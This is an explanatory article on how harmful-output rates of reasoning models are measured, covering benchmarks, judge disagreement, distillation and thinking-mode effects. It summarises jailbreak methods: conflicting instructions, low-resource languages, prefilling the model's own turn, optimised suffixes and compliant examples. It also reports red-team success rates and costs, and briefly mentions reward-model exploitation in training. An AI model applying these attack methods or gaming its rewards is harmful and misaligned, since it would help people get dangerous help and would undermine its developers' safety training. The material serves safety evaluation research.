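# Safety of reasoning models under adversarial and multilingual prompting

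## What are reasoning models, and how is harmful output measured?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the text that follows, addressed to the user, is the final answer. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) made the design well known, mainly through large gains in mathematics and programming. The trace also matters for safety, because a model that would once have refused or complied within its first few words may now write hundreds or thousands of words first, and those words affect what it writes next.

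### How a reasoning model works

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, so the trace serves as extra input for the final answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write the process as *T, A = M(x, C)*, where the model *M* takes a prompt *x* and its context *C* and returns a trace *T* and an answer *A*. Users could already get something similar from ordinary models by asking them to work step by step, which is called chain-of-thought prompting, but a reasoning model does this without being asked.

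Developers can teach the habit through reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, simple rules check the result and the format of each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, made 16 attempts at each question, and the algorithm scored every attempt against its group:

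score = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Ignoring any reward for format, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 while the other 12 earn 0, the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. This scheme doesn't reward or penalise the content of the trace, which DeepSeek deliberately left unconstrained. R1-Zero's accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% as its traces grew longer.

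For R1 itself, DeepSeek later added a reward model for harmlessness, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. This model scored the reasoning trace together with the answer, while the reward for helpfulness covered only the answer. DeepSeek used both rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second reinforcement-learning stage, because it found that more steps with them might teach the model to exploit flaws in the reward models.

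Developers can also build a reasoning model by distillation, which takes less computing. They train a smaller model, called a distilled model, on the outputs of a larger one, in this case its reasoning traces. DeepSeek released several distilled models built on the open Qwen and Llama models. Alibaba's Qwen team reports in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) that distilling its small models takes a tenth of the computing time that its full four-stage training would.

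Qwen3 is also a hybrid model, which can answer with or without a trace. The setting that turns the trace on is called thinking mode. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when this mode is off, the software places an empty trace at the start of the model's turn. The model has learned to answer directly after it. Hybrids let safety researchers compare how the same model responds to the same request with thinking on and off. Thinking modes are now common. Of the 21 open models in *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that handle images and video as well as text, 13 have an official one.

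DeepSeek-R1 displays its reasoning trace, whereas OpenAI withheld o1's raw trace and showed users a summary. Outside researchers can check a visible trace for harmful content, but they can check only the final answer when the developer hides the trace.

### Refusal training and jailbreaks

Pretraining on vast amounts of text gives a model abilities that its developer does not want everyone to be able to use. Developers therefore add safety training, which uses ratings from people or other models to make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. An ordinary model usually refuses straight away. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw a different pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and one of its distilled models. These models refused in the final answer when the reasoning trace concluded that a request was unsafe, but not when the trace found the request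 acceptable or did not address its safety.

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) studied attackers who can only type into a chat window, and proposed two explanations for why these attacks succeed.

One way safety training can fail is known as competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these goals can conflict. An attacker can word a request so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction, or would be an unlikely continuation of the text.

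Their other explanation is mismatched generalization, which means that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than capability training. A model learns codes, unusual formats and dozens of languages during pretraining, but the examples that teach it to refuse are much less varied. It can therefore understand and answer a harmful request written in a form those examples don't cover, instead of refusing it.

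Wei and colleagues built attacks based on both ideas and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of spring 2023. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts, including all 32 that came from the developers' own safety testing. Control tests supported the first explanation in particular, because GPT-4 stopped complying when the researchers reversed or neutralised the instruction meant to create the conflict. These results are good evidence that the two ideas help people find jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that they explain all jailbreaks. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the causes as insufficiently understood. Wei and colleagues also argued that scale alone would not help, because a larger model keeps the same conflict of goals and its safety training may not cover its new abilities; long reasoning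 is one such ability.

Training data covers languages unevenly. High-resource languages, such as English and Chinese, have a lot of text in the training data, while low-resource languages, such as Swahili and Nepali, have little. One common convention calls a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. A low-resource language can still have many speakers; Swahili has tens of millions. A model's training data may include enough Swahili for it to interpret a harmful request but hardly any Swahili examples of refusing one.

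### The harmful-output rate

The usual measure is a simple fraction:

harmful-output rate = harmful responses ÷ harmful requests × 100%

When the prompts use a jailbreak, researchers call the same fraction the attack success rate, and some papers use that name for plain requests too. For a reasoning model, researchers must first decide whether "response" means the final answer alone or the trace and the answer together.

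Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests. The model gives 20 harmful final answers and refuses the other 180 requests, but in 30 of those refusals the trace contains the harmful material. The failure rate is 20 ÷ 200 = 10% if only final answers are judged. If a harmful trace counts as a failure even when a refusal follows, the rate is (20 + 30) ÷ 200 = 25% for the same outputs. The difference can be large in practice. On one benchmark, without outside filters, *DeepSeek-R1* reports a safety score for its model of 58% with the trace hidden and 35% with the trace counted.

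Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, apply the stricter rule that a response is safe only if both the trace and the answer are safe. This makes sense for an open model, because anyone can read its trace. For a service that hides the trace, the answer alone is closer to what an attacker gets. The stricter rule also makes judging harder, because a trace may restate a harmful request just to reject it.

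### The benchmarks

Five collections of harmful requests recur in this research.

AdvBench has 520 requests written by a language model. Testers originally counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. Souly, Lu and colleagues point out in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that 24 of the 520 requests all ask how to make a bomb.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 with text only and the rest with images. A hundred of the text items ask for copyrighted material. A language model trained for the purpose labels the responses, except those to the copyright items, which a program checks for copied text.

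StrongREJECT has 313 requests in six categories, all specific enough for a grader to check the answers. Its judge model classifies each response as a refusal or not, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. Both ratings are then rescaled to between 0 and 1. A refusal scores 0, and any other response scores the average of the two rescaled ratings. For example, a response rated 4 for specificity (0.75) and 3 for convincingness (0.5) scores 0.625. Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human raters. A judge that matched refusal phrases overrated the responses by 0.48 on average, while their own judge overrated them by 0.01.

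SORRY-Bench contains about 450 requests, divided evenly among some 45 kinds of harm, plus reworded, encoded and translated versions of each request. A small language model trained on human labels classifies whether each response complies. MultiJail consists of 315 harmful English requests that human translators put into nine other languages, including Chinese and Swahili. In the original study, GPT-4 judged the responses.

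### Why rates from different papers do not compare

Two papers can report harmful output rates of 10% and 40% for the same model without either being wrong, partly because they test different requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a set of 160 "harmful" prompts on which models appeared to fail 31% to 52% of the time with no jailbreak. Some of the prompts asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps, which a model has no good reason to refuse. The mix of harms also matters. DeepSeek traced much of R1's weak HarmBench result to copyright, including requests for song lyrics, so the overall score alone doesn't show how R1 handles requests about weapons.

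Measured attack success can depend as much on the judge as on the model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under one attack, and the success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. HarmBench's classifier made the older model look more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%). OpenAI's moderation tool made the newer one look more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%), partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. A human annotator found little difference between the models. The gap between judges was much wider in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), where attacks through low-resource languages scored 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a judge that followed StrongREJECT's criteria. Results on the same benchmark may also come from different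 judges. On HarmBench, for example, DeepSeek found judging by a smaller model unreliable and used GPT-4o instead.

Using one judge throughout makes a comparison fairer but does not guarantee that it is fair. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic:

measured rate = share of harmful responses caught × true rate + share of safe responses wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)

If 20% of the responses from each of two models are harmful, a judge might catch 90% of the harmful responses from both but wrongly flag 5% of the first model's safe responses and 15% of the second's. The measured rates would then be 22% and 30%, though the models are equally safe. Comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary models are prone to this kind of error because reasoning models' responses are longer and look different. Mazeika and colleagues also found that changing the maximum response length could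 shift the measured rate by up to 30% under keyword matching, and they fixed the limit at 512 tokens. Many reasoning traces would exceed that limit before the final answer began.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, that chance is about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first attack was scored on the best of 392 responses per request, and the second on a single response.

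The effect of repeated attempts also depends on sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. When Chouldechova and colleagues took one response per request from Llama 2, the success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. When they took the best of 49 responses, the rate rose with temperature, because more randomness raised many requests' chance of success from almost none to a small one. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 at an ordinary temperature. By StrongREJECT's criteria, none succeeded on a single try, but half did when each was sent 100 times.

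Finally, a company may run filters outside the model that block requests or withdraw answers. DeepSeek's service checks each user message against a list of keywords and passes suspicious conversations to a second model for review. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that under jailbreaks, 85.9% of R1's responses were unsafe without this system and 4.3% with it, while the share of rejections rose from 1.9% to 87.3%. Researchers who download an open model usually test it without filters, while those who test a commercial model through its provider's service test the model and its filters together. A low rate of unsafe responses from the commercial model may therefore be due to strict filters, even if the model would comply without them.

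## How do harmful-output rates compare across large and small reasoning models?

Tests of reasoning models have found no consistent relation between size and harmful output. Among open models, some small ones rank among the safest and others among the least safe, and in most families the larger versions are easier to attack. Size means the number of parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training, so a 70B model has 70 billion. Small models usually differ from large ones in other ways, because developers make many small models by distillation and put unequal effort into safety. Early comparisons did not separate these differences from the effect of size.

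### The first comparisons, early 2025

In January 2025, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues at two Spanish universities sent the same 1,260 harmful prompts to DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release (*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). A language model wrote the prompts, three for each combination of 14 kinds of harm, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, and many referred to recent news. GPT-3.5 judged the responses, and the researchers checked by hand every response that it labelled unsafe or could not classify. They confirmed 151 unsafe responses from R1 (12.0%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%). R1's unsafe responses were also more clear-cut and often more detailed, while many of o3-mini's were borderline.

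The "R1" in this test was the 70B version, a distilled model built on Meta's Llama, because the full 671-billion-parameter model was too big for the team's computer. The team ran it locally with no filter. In contrast, OpenAI's interface answered 565 of the 1,260 prompts (44.8%) with a policy-violation message, apparently before the prompts reached o3-mini, and the researchers counted all of these responses as safe. They acknowledge that they were testing OpenAI's whole system, not o3-mini by itself.

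Of the 695 prompts that got past the filter, o3-mini answered 15 (2.2%) unsafely. To reach R1's total of 151, it would have had to answer 136 of the blocked prompts (24%) unsafely. That seems unlikely, since a filter probably catches the more blatant requests, which models refuse most readily. The team had also sent these prompts to GPT-4 and GPT-4o in an earlier study, when OpenAI had no such filter. Before any manual check, the judge flagged 59 of GPT-4's responses, 79 of GPT-4o's and 161 of R1's. The distilled R1 was therefore probably less safe than OpenAI's models of the time, but the tenfold gap is between an unfiltered model and a filtered service.

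The filter was just as active in the team's larger test of o3-mini before its release, stopping about 45% of the 10,080 prompts. In *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025), Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues report 87 confirmed unsafe responses (0.9% of all prompts). They advised OpenAI to rerun the blocked prompts if the public version was going to lack the filter. Neither test can show whether a small model was safer than a large one, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters o3-mini has, and "mini" is only a rough guide to its size.

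At the end of January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated search for a jailbreak for each of 50 randomly chosen HarmBench prompts. The search succeeded on all 50 against DeepSeek-R1, for less than $50 in total. According to Futurism, the attack success rate in the same test was 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 96% for Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model.

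Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, might have compromised R1's safety. The Llama result weakens that explanation, because a model with no reasoning training resisted only two more of the 50 prompts than R1 did (96% is 48 successful attacks). The difference between R1 and o1-preview is much too large to be chance, although with only 50 prompts, o1-preview's true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 40%. Cisco attributed o1's lower rate to its "model guardrails", which could include filters as well as training.

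In February 2025, Zhou and colleagues tested the full R1 and the distilled 70B version side by side. They also tested a non-reasoning counterpart for each, DeepSeek-V3 for the full model and Llama 3.3 for the distilled one, and included o3-mini for comparison. Four of their tests used harmful requests without a jailbreak: 5,694 prompts based on company policies and government regulations, 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, 500 tasks that involved running malicious code, and 200 conversations in which the model was supposed to deceive another model by phishing. The fifth used 810 jailbreak prompts. The table shows the harmful-output rate for final answers as a percentage or, for phishing, the percentage of conversations in which the model attempted the deception.

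| Test | Llama 3.3 (70B) | R1 70B (distilled) | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 (671B) | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and regulations | 47.1 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 48.4 | 29.9 |
| Cyberattacks | 72.9 | 77.7 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 19.1 |
| Malicious code | 29.6 | 56.8 | 17.8 | 50.4 | 4.6 |
| Phishing | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 82.1 | 74.6 | 84.6 | 73.9 | 56.6 |

The full R1 has nearly ten times as many parameters as the distilled version, but the two had similar safety results. The full model did about six points better on two of the tests and 15 points worse on cyberattacks, and the two were equally safe under jailbreaks. The distilled model was less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four tests with plain requests, with the largest gap on malicious code, but somewhat safer under jailbreaks.

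The widest gap by far is between o3-mini and the other models, but it shrinks under jailbreaks, where even o3-mini failed more than half the time. General caution may explain a little of o3-mini's advantage, but the difference in how often it refuses harmless prompts is too small to explain the rest. It fully refused 7.2% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 3.2% for the full R1.

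Harmful responses from larger models appeared to be more severe. In the phishing test, Zhou and colleagues had a model grade the attacker's persuasion, rapport and argumentation from 0 to 5. The full R1 averaged 2.89, DeepSeek-V3 2.17, the distilled R1 1.96 and Llama 3.3 1.61. The two highest-scoring models, R1 and DeepSeek-V3, are also the largest, and each reasoning model scored above its non-reasoning counterpart. Two models can therefore have the same harmful-output rate while one gives an attacker considerably more help.

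### A common test for 32 open models

A fair comparison of model sizes needs many models, the same prompts, one judge and no filters. The January 2026 study by Li and colleagues at Huawei comes closest to this. They ran 32 open models from 13 families on their own machines. The models had 3B to 235B parameters, were released between September 2023 and December 2025, and included reasoning models, ordinary models and ten hybrids. The study used about 22,000 prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT, SORRY-Bench and XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts alongside safe ones that resemble them. StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench also supplied 56 jailbreaks.

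The study combined these prompts with four more attacks, all of which add text imitating the start of a reasoning trace in which the model has already accepted the request. The text goes either at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the model's turn, and each version has a weaker and a stronger form. Running every combination of model, prompt and attack took 4.6 million calls. An 8B model from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained to recognise unsafe content, classified each response nine times, and the study used the majority label.

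Li and colleagues ranked the models by taking each model's highest harmful-response rate on each dataset under any condition, then averaging those rates across the five datasets. For example, a model that gives harmful responses to 2% of a dataset's prompts as they stand, 6% with text added to the prompt and 40% with text added to its own turn scores 40% for that dataset. The ranking therefore mostly reflects the attack on the model's own turn, the strongest of the four, which an attacker can use only where a service or an open model permits it. Hybrid models were also at a disadvantage because the researchers attacked them with thinking mode on and off and counted the worse result.

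OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was the safest model, even though it is a hybrid, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The safest families were GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3. The least safe were Seed-OSS, Mistral's 2023 model and the models DeepSeek distilled from R1.

Li and colleagues found no general correlation between parameter count and attack success across all 32 models. Within families, larger models were more vulnerable in GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and the distilled R1 series, while in Gemma the smaller model was more vulnerable. These trends rest on few models, with only two each for GPT-OSS and Gemma. Two models are enough to show that a larger model isn't always safer, but not that larger models are generally more vulnerable.

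The results for Qwen3 on SORRY-Bench show how easily the direction can change. With thinking mode on and none of the four added attacks, the 8B model had a harmful-output rate of 15.6% and the 32B model 21.9%. With it off, the order was reversed, at 8.8% and 7.0%. Li and colleagues' rule of counting unsafe traces matters as well, because most of the 32B model's extra failures were in its traces:

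| Qwen3 with thinking mode on | Unsafe trace | Unsafe final answer | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 9.5% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| 32B | 16.8% | 13.3% | 21.9% |

The larger model is less than two points worse on final answers alone, but more than six points worse when traces count.

Even the parameter count is ambiguous for some of these models. Many recent ones have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a few parts of the model for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters in total but uses only about 3 billion at a time. Its rate in the same test was 15.4%, close to that of the 8B model. The three safest models in the study all have this design, but Li and colleagues do not attribute their safety to it, because the models also differ in their training data and methods.

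### Distillation

Many people use distilled reasoning models because these are the versions that run on modest hardware. Distillation changes a model's behaviour without changing its size, so comparing a distilled model with the model it was built on should show the effect of distillation.

The largest effect in the study by Li and colleagues is in a 70B model. On AdvBench's 520 requests, with the attacker's text at the end of the prompt, the attack success rate was 7.9% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 58.6% for the distilled R1 model built on Llama. Some of this difference could come from changes between Llama versions, because Zhou and colleagues identify the starting point of the 70B distilled model as Llama 3.3, a later release. Against Llama 3.3, Zhou and colleagues found increases of 4 to 27 percentage points on plain requests, using different prompts and a different judge. Both studies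 suggest a loss of safety, but the jump from 7.9% to 58.6% shouldn't be taken as the typical effect of distillation.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the extra training weakened Llama's earlier refusals, as other researchers have seen when fine-tuning safe models on new data. Li and colleagues describe distillation as a balance between safety and the reasoning and instruction-following it is meant to improve. If too few training examples concern safety, the model gets better at following instructions while its refusals weaken.

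Li and colleagues found that distillation made two of the five models they compared more resistant, rather than less, to attacks that add text to the prompt. One was Qwen3-8B. On SORRY-Bench, under the stronger form of that attack, the harmful-output rate was 16.1% for Alibaba's own version with thinking mode on and 9.0% for the version distilled from R1. When the attacker wrote the start of the model's turn instead, the rates were almost equal, at 36.5% and 37.3%. The other was a 32B Qwen model that had not been through instruction training before distillation, so it had learned few refusals that distillation could weaken.

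The result in these cases may depend on the starting model. Llama started with a low harmful-output rate and became much less safe, while Qwen3-8B had more room to improve. Five pairs of models are too few to confirm this, and they differ in more than their starting rates. Li and colleagues still conclude that plain distillation on reasoning data generally makes a model less safe, and that developers should treat safety as a separate goal during distillation.

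### The developer's safety work

Reasoning models with the same number of parameters often differ in harmful-output rate, even when neither was distilled from R1. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B in April 2025 and a retrained reasoning version of the same size in July. On SORRY-Bench, the harmful-output rate fell from 16.8% to 2.0% with the stronger text added to the prompt, and from 35.0% to 15.2% with the text at the start of the model's turn. The change between versions was larger than any difference between Qwen3 models of different sizes in that test. Safety training may not explain all of the change, because the April model was a hybrid and the July model always reasons.

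Other comparisons in the study fit the same pattern. The attack success rate of Mistral's 14B model from December 2025 was 40.2% lower than that of its 7B model from September 2023. However, three models from the second half of 2025, ranging from 7B to more than 36B, were less safe than Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had released more than a year earlier.

Models with the same base and size can also differ in safety because of the last stages of training. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next-80B ranked second for safety among the 32 models, while the instruction-following version did worse than Gemma models with 12B and 27B parameters. In Mistral's 14B pair, however, the reasoning version was less safe.

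Li and colleagues interpret the gaps between model families as reflecting how much each company invested in safety. That is plausible, but they have no independent measure of investment. Companies seldom publish how many safety examples they used or how long they trained on them, so Li and colleagues infer the investment from the same results it is supposed to explain. The results more firmly support the conclusion that something in the later training matters more than parameter count.

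### The newest models

By 2026, leading models refused nearly all plain requests from the older benchmarks. Li and colleagues tested eight commercial set-ups on AdvBench. Without an attack, seven of them gave harmful responses to at most 2.5% of the requests; the exception was a text-completion interface to DeepSeek V3.2. The rate was 1.7% for GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, and 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With rates this low, plain AdvBench requests are no longer useful for comparing large and small models.

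A model can refuse every plain harmful request and still have almost no resistance to jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports this result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was tested in May 2026 for the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The test requests concerned cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused all of them when they were sent without a jailbreak, but under each of three jailbreaks it complied with 98% to 100% in every domain. One jailbreak was already public and worked without changes, although it had been written for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers developed the other two in 45 and 150 minutes, and one of these required control over the start of the model's turn. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacks did not make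 its answers useless.

R1's successor had thus learned to refuse harmful requests in their familiar form, but not when they were disguised. Some more capable models from other companies have done better. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, the cost was $58 across all domains and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

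All four are frontier models, so size is unlikely to explain a difference of more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI attributes it to layers of defence that some developers had built over more than a year, including filters on the model's inputs and outputs. The dollar figures assume an attacker with little skill who relies on FAR.AI's tools. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

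Safeguards can vary independently of model size. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for approved organisations. Fable can therefore block a request in these fields that Mythos answers, even though their parameters are identical.

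Anthropic's own jailbreak results are hard to compare with harmful-output rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September version, Fable 5.1, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and mixed results on standard safety tests compared with Mythos 5. In July, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new filter for Fable 5 stopped one jailbreak technique, which had led the US government to impose export controls, in over 99% of cases. That figure does not cover other attacks.

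For the latest OpenAI and Google models, the security company Gray Swan publishes comparable rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds in getting help with chemical or biological weapons:

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

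These rates are per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 attempts at the chemical requests would succeed at least once about 51% of the time against Astra and 95% against Neon. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, the success rate per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The two GPT-6.2 models and Neon are closed, so their rates may partly reflect filters as well as training.

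The same issue affects the Safety Index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. A model that refused everything would therefore not get the top score. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as political bias. Four of its five tests are adapted from public ones, and the fifth checks whether models still refuse under common jailbreaks.

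Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models locally, without safety filters. This reflects what a determined attacker would face, but it also repeats the imbalance between o3-mini and R1 in January 2025. One of the five tests is based on FORTRESS, a benchmark from Scale AI. In the original version, Scale Labs gives a harm score of zero to any harmful prompt that a provider's filter blocks, but doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal, so a filter can improve a model's result but can't worsen it.

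A ranking of only open models avoids that imbalance. In December 2026 the evaluation company Arena published one for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each to 15 open models five times in an offline environment. On average the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had the highest at 44.2%. The models with the lowest and highest rates both have names, "Small" and "Flash", that companies give to their lighter models.

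Arena's repeated runs also show that failures cluster. M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five tries with 68.3% of requests, whereas an independent 44.2% chance of complying on every try would have put that figure at about 95%. It complied often with some requests and consistently refused others, so an estimate that treats all attempts as independent, like the one for 50 attempts above, will tend to overstate how many requests an attacker can eventually get through.

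## Does switching reasoning on make the same model less safe?

Switching reasoning on usually makes the same model less safe, but often by only a few percentage points. Most of the evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In nearly every test, they give harmful final answers more often with thinking mode on. A few models from other developers become safer. Researchers have reported much larger increases in harmful output, but many of those come from comparing two different models or from counting harmful reasoning traces that end in a refusal.

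### Why compare a model with itself?

A reasoning model and an ordinary model usually differ in more than the reasoning trace. Their developers may have used different training data and put different effort into safety, and either can change how often a model produces harmful output. Testing one hybrid model with thinking on and off avoids this problem because the weights stay the same.

The open OLMo 3 models show how much training alone can affect safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested several 7B versions built on the same base model but trained by reinforcement learning on different material. On SORRY-Bench, the version trained to follow instructions gave harmful final answers to 10.3% of requests. The rate was 25.7% for the version trained on code, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for general tasks. The finished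 reasoning version of OLMo 3 was also less safe than the finished instruction-following version (7.6% against 3.9%). Latif and colleagues do not attribute this gap to reasoning, because the two versions had different training data and objectives.

On/off tests have limits too. Switching thinking off does not completely stop a hybrid model from reasoning. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on competition mathematics problems with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with it on. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the off setting in released hybrid models as "a softened form of thinking". If the same happens with harmful requests, on/off tests compare more reasoning with less and may understate the effect of reasoning on safety. The remaining reasoning may be smaller for harmful requests, though, because even ordinary models write out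 their working on mathematics problems. Developers also train the two modes on different examples, which could cause part of any safety gap between them.

### Increases in Qwen3

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent three Qwen3 models 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a large synthetic collection of jailbreak prompts, with reasoning on and off. They labelled the answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. Latif and colleagues ran a similar test on four smaller versions of Qwen3, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were harmful and does not count harmful reasoning traces.

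| Qwen3 model | Study | Thinking off | Thinking on | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Latif and colleagues | 47.1 | 52.8 | 5.7 |
| 1.7B | Latif and colleagues | 31.7 | 40.8 | 9.1 |
| 4B | Latif and colleagues | 16.4 | 18.9 | 2.5 |
| 8B | Latif and colleagues | 18.3 | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| 8B | Mao and colleagues | 35.4 | 41.4 | 6.0 |
| 14B | Mao and colleagues | 32.3 | 35.6 | 3.3 |
| 32B | Mao and colleagues | 30.9 | 41.5 | 10.6 |

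With 2,000 requests in each mode, chance alone could produce a gap of about three points. In the test by Mao and colleagues, the increases for the 8B and 32B models are well above that, while the 14B model's is only just above it. The 32B model was the safest of the three with thinking off, but no safer than the 8B model with thinking on. The exact size of its increase is uncertain, because its rate was 35.2%, not 41.5%, in the paper's main experiments, which used 250 WildJailbreak prompts and apparently had thinking on.

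Thinking mode can look safer than it is when a model uses up its token limit on the trace and never reaches a final answer. If testers count the missing answer as a refusal, the harmful-output rate falls for a reason unrelated to safety. Latif and colleagues excluded these cases. Among requests that got an answer in both modes, thinking mode raised the harmful-output rate by 6.2, 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The increases for the three smaller models were statistically significant.

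*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports much larger gaps. With thinking switched on, the safety rate fell from 75.6% to 52.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 99.8% to 75.0% for a 7B Pangu model from Huawei. In the table, harmful answers from Qwen3-8B rose by only 1.7 and 6.0 points. Qwen3-8B was less safe with thinking on in all three tests, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the requests and the judge.

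### The Cost of Thinking

*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) tested nine models against four kinds of automated jailbreak, using harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. One attack adds an optimised string of characters to the request, and another adds an example of a harmful question with a compliant answer. A third searches for fluent wording that gets past refusals, and the fourth uses special markers to make the attacker's text look like the model's own. An attack counted as successful only if three judge models all labelled the response harmful. In a check against 1,440 responses labelled by people, this rule almost never marked a harmless response as harmful.

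The attack success rate was higher in thinking mode in 64 of the 72 comparisons, lower in four and equal in four. However, the comparisons vary widely in quality.

The most useful 32 comparisons come from Yang's tests of four Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 8B, with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the attack success rate in 29 of them. On AdvBench, for example, the optimised string succeeded against Qwen3-8B on 0.8% of requests with thinking off and 9.2% with it on. Thinking lowered the rate in two comparisons, both for the 1.7B model under the attack that adds an example. On AdvBench, that attack's success rate fell from 75.6% to 55.2%.

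Even these results call for some caution. Under the attack that searches for wording, each model's rates on AdvBench and HarmBench match to within 0.1 points. Different sets of requests are very unlikely to match this closely in all four models, so it is safer to count each matching pair once, which leaves 25 increases in 28 comparisons. The judges probably also counted harmful traces, because the instructions Yang gave them include a sample "answer" that begins with a trace.

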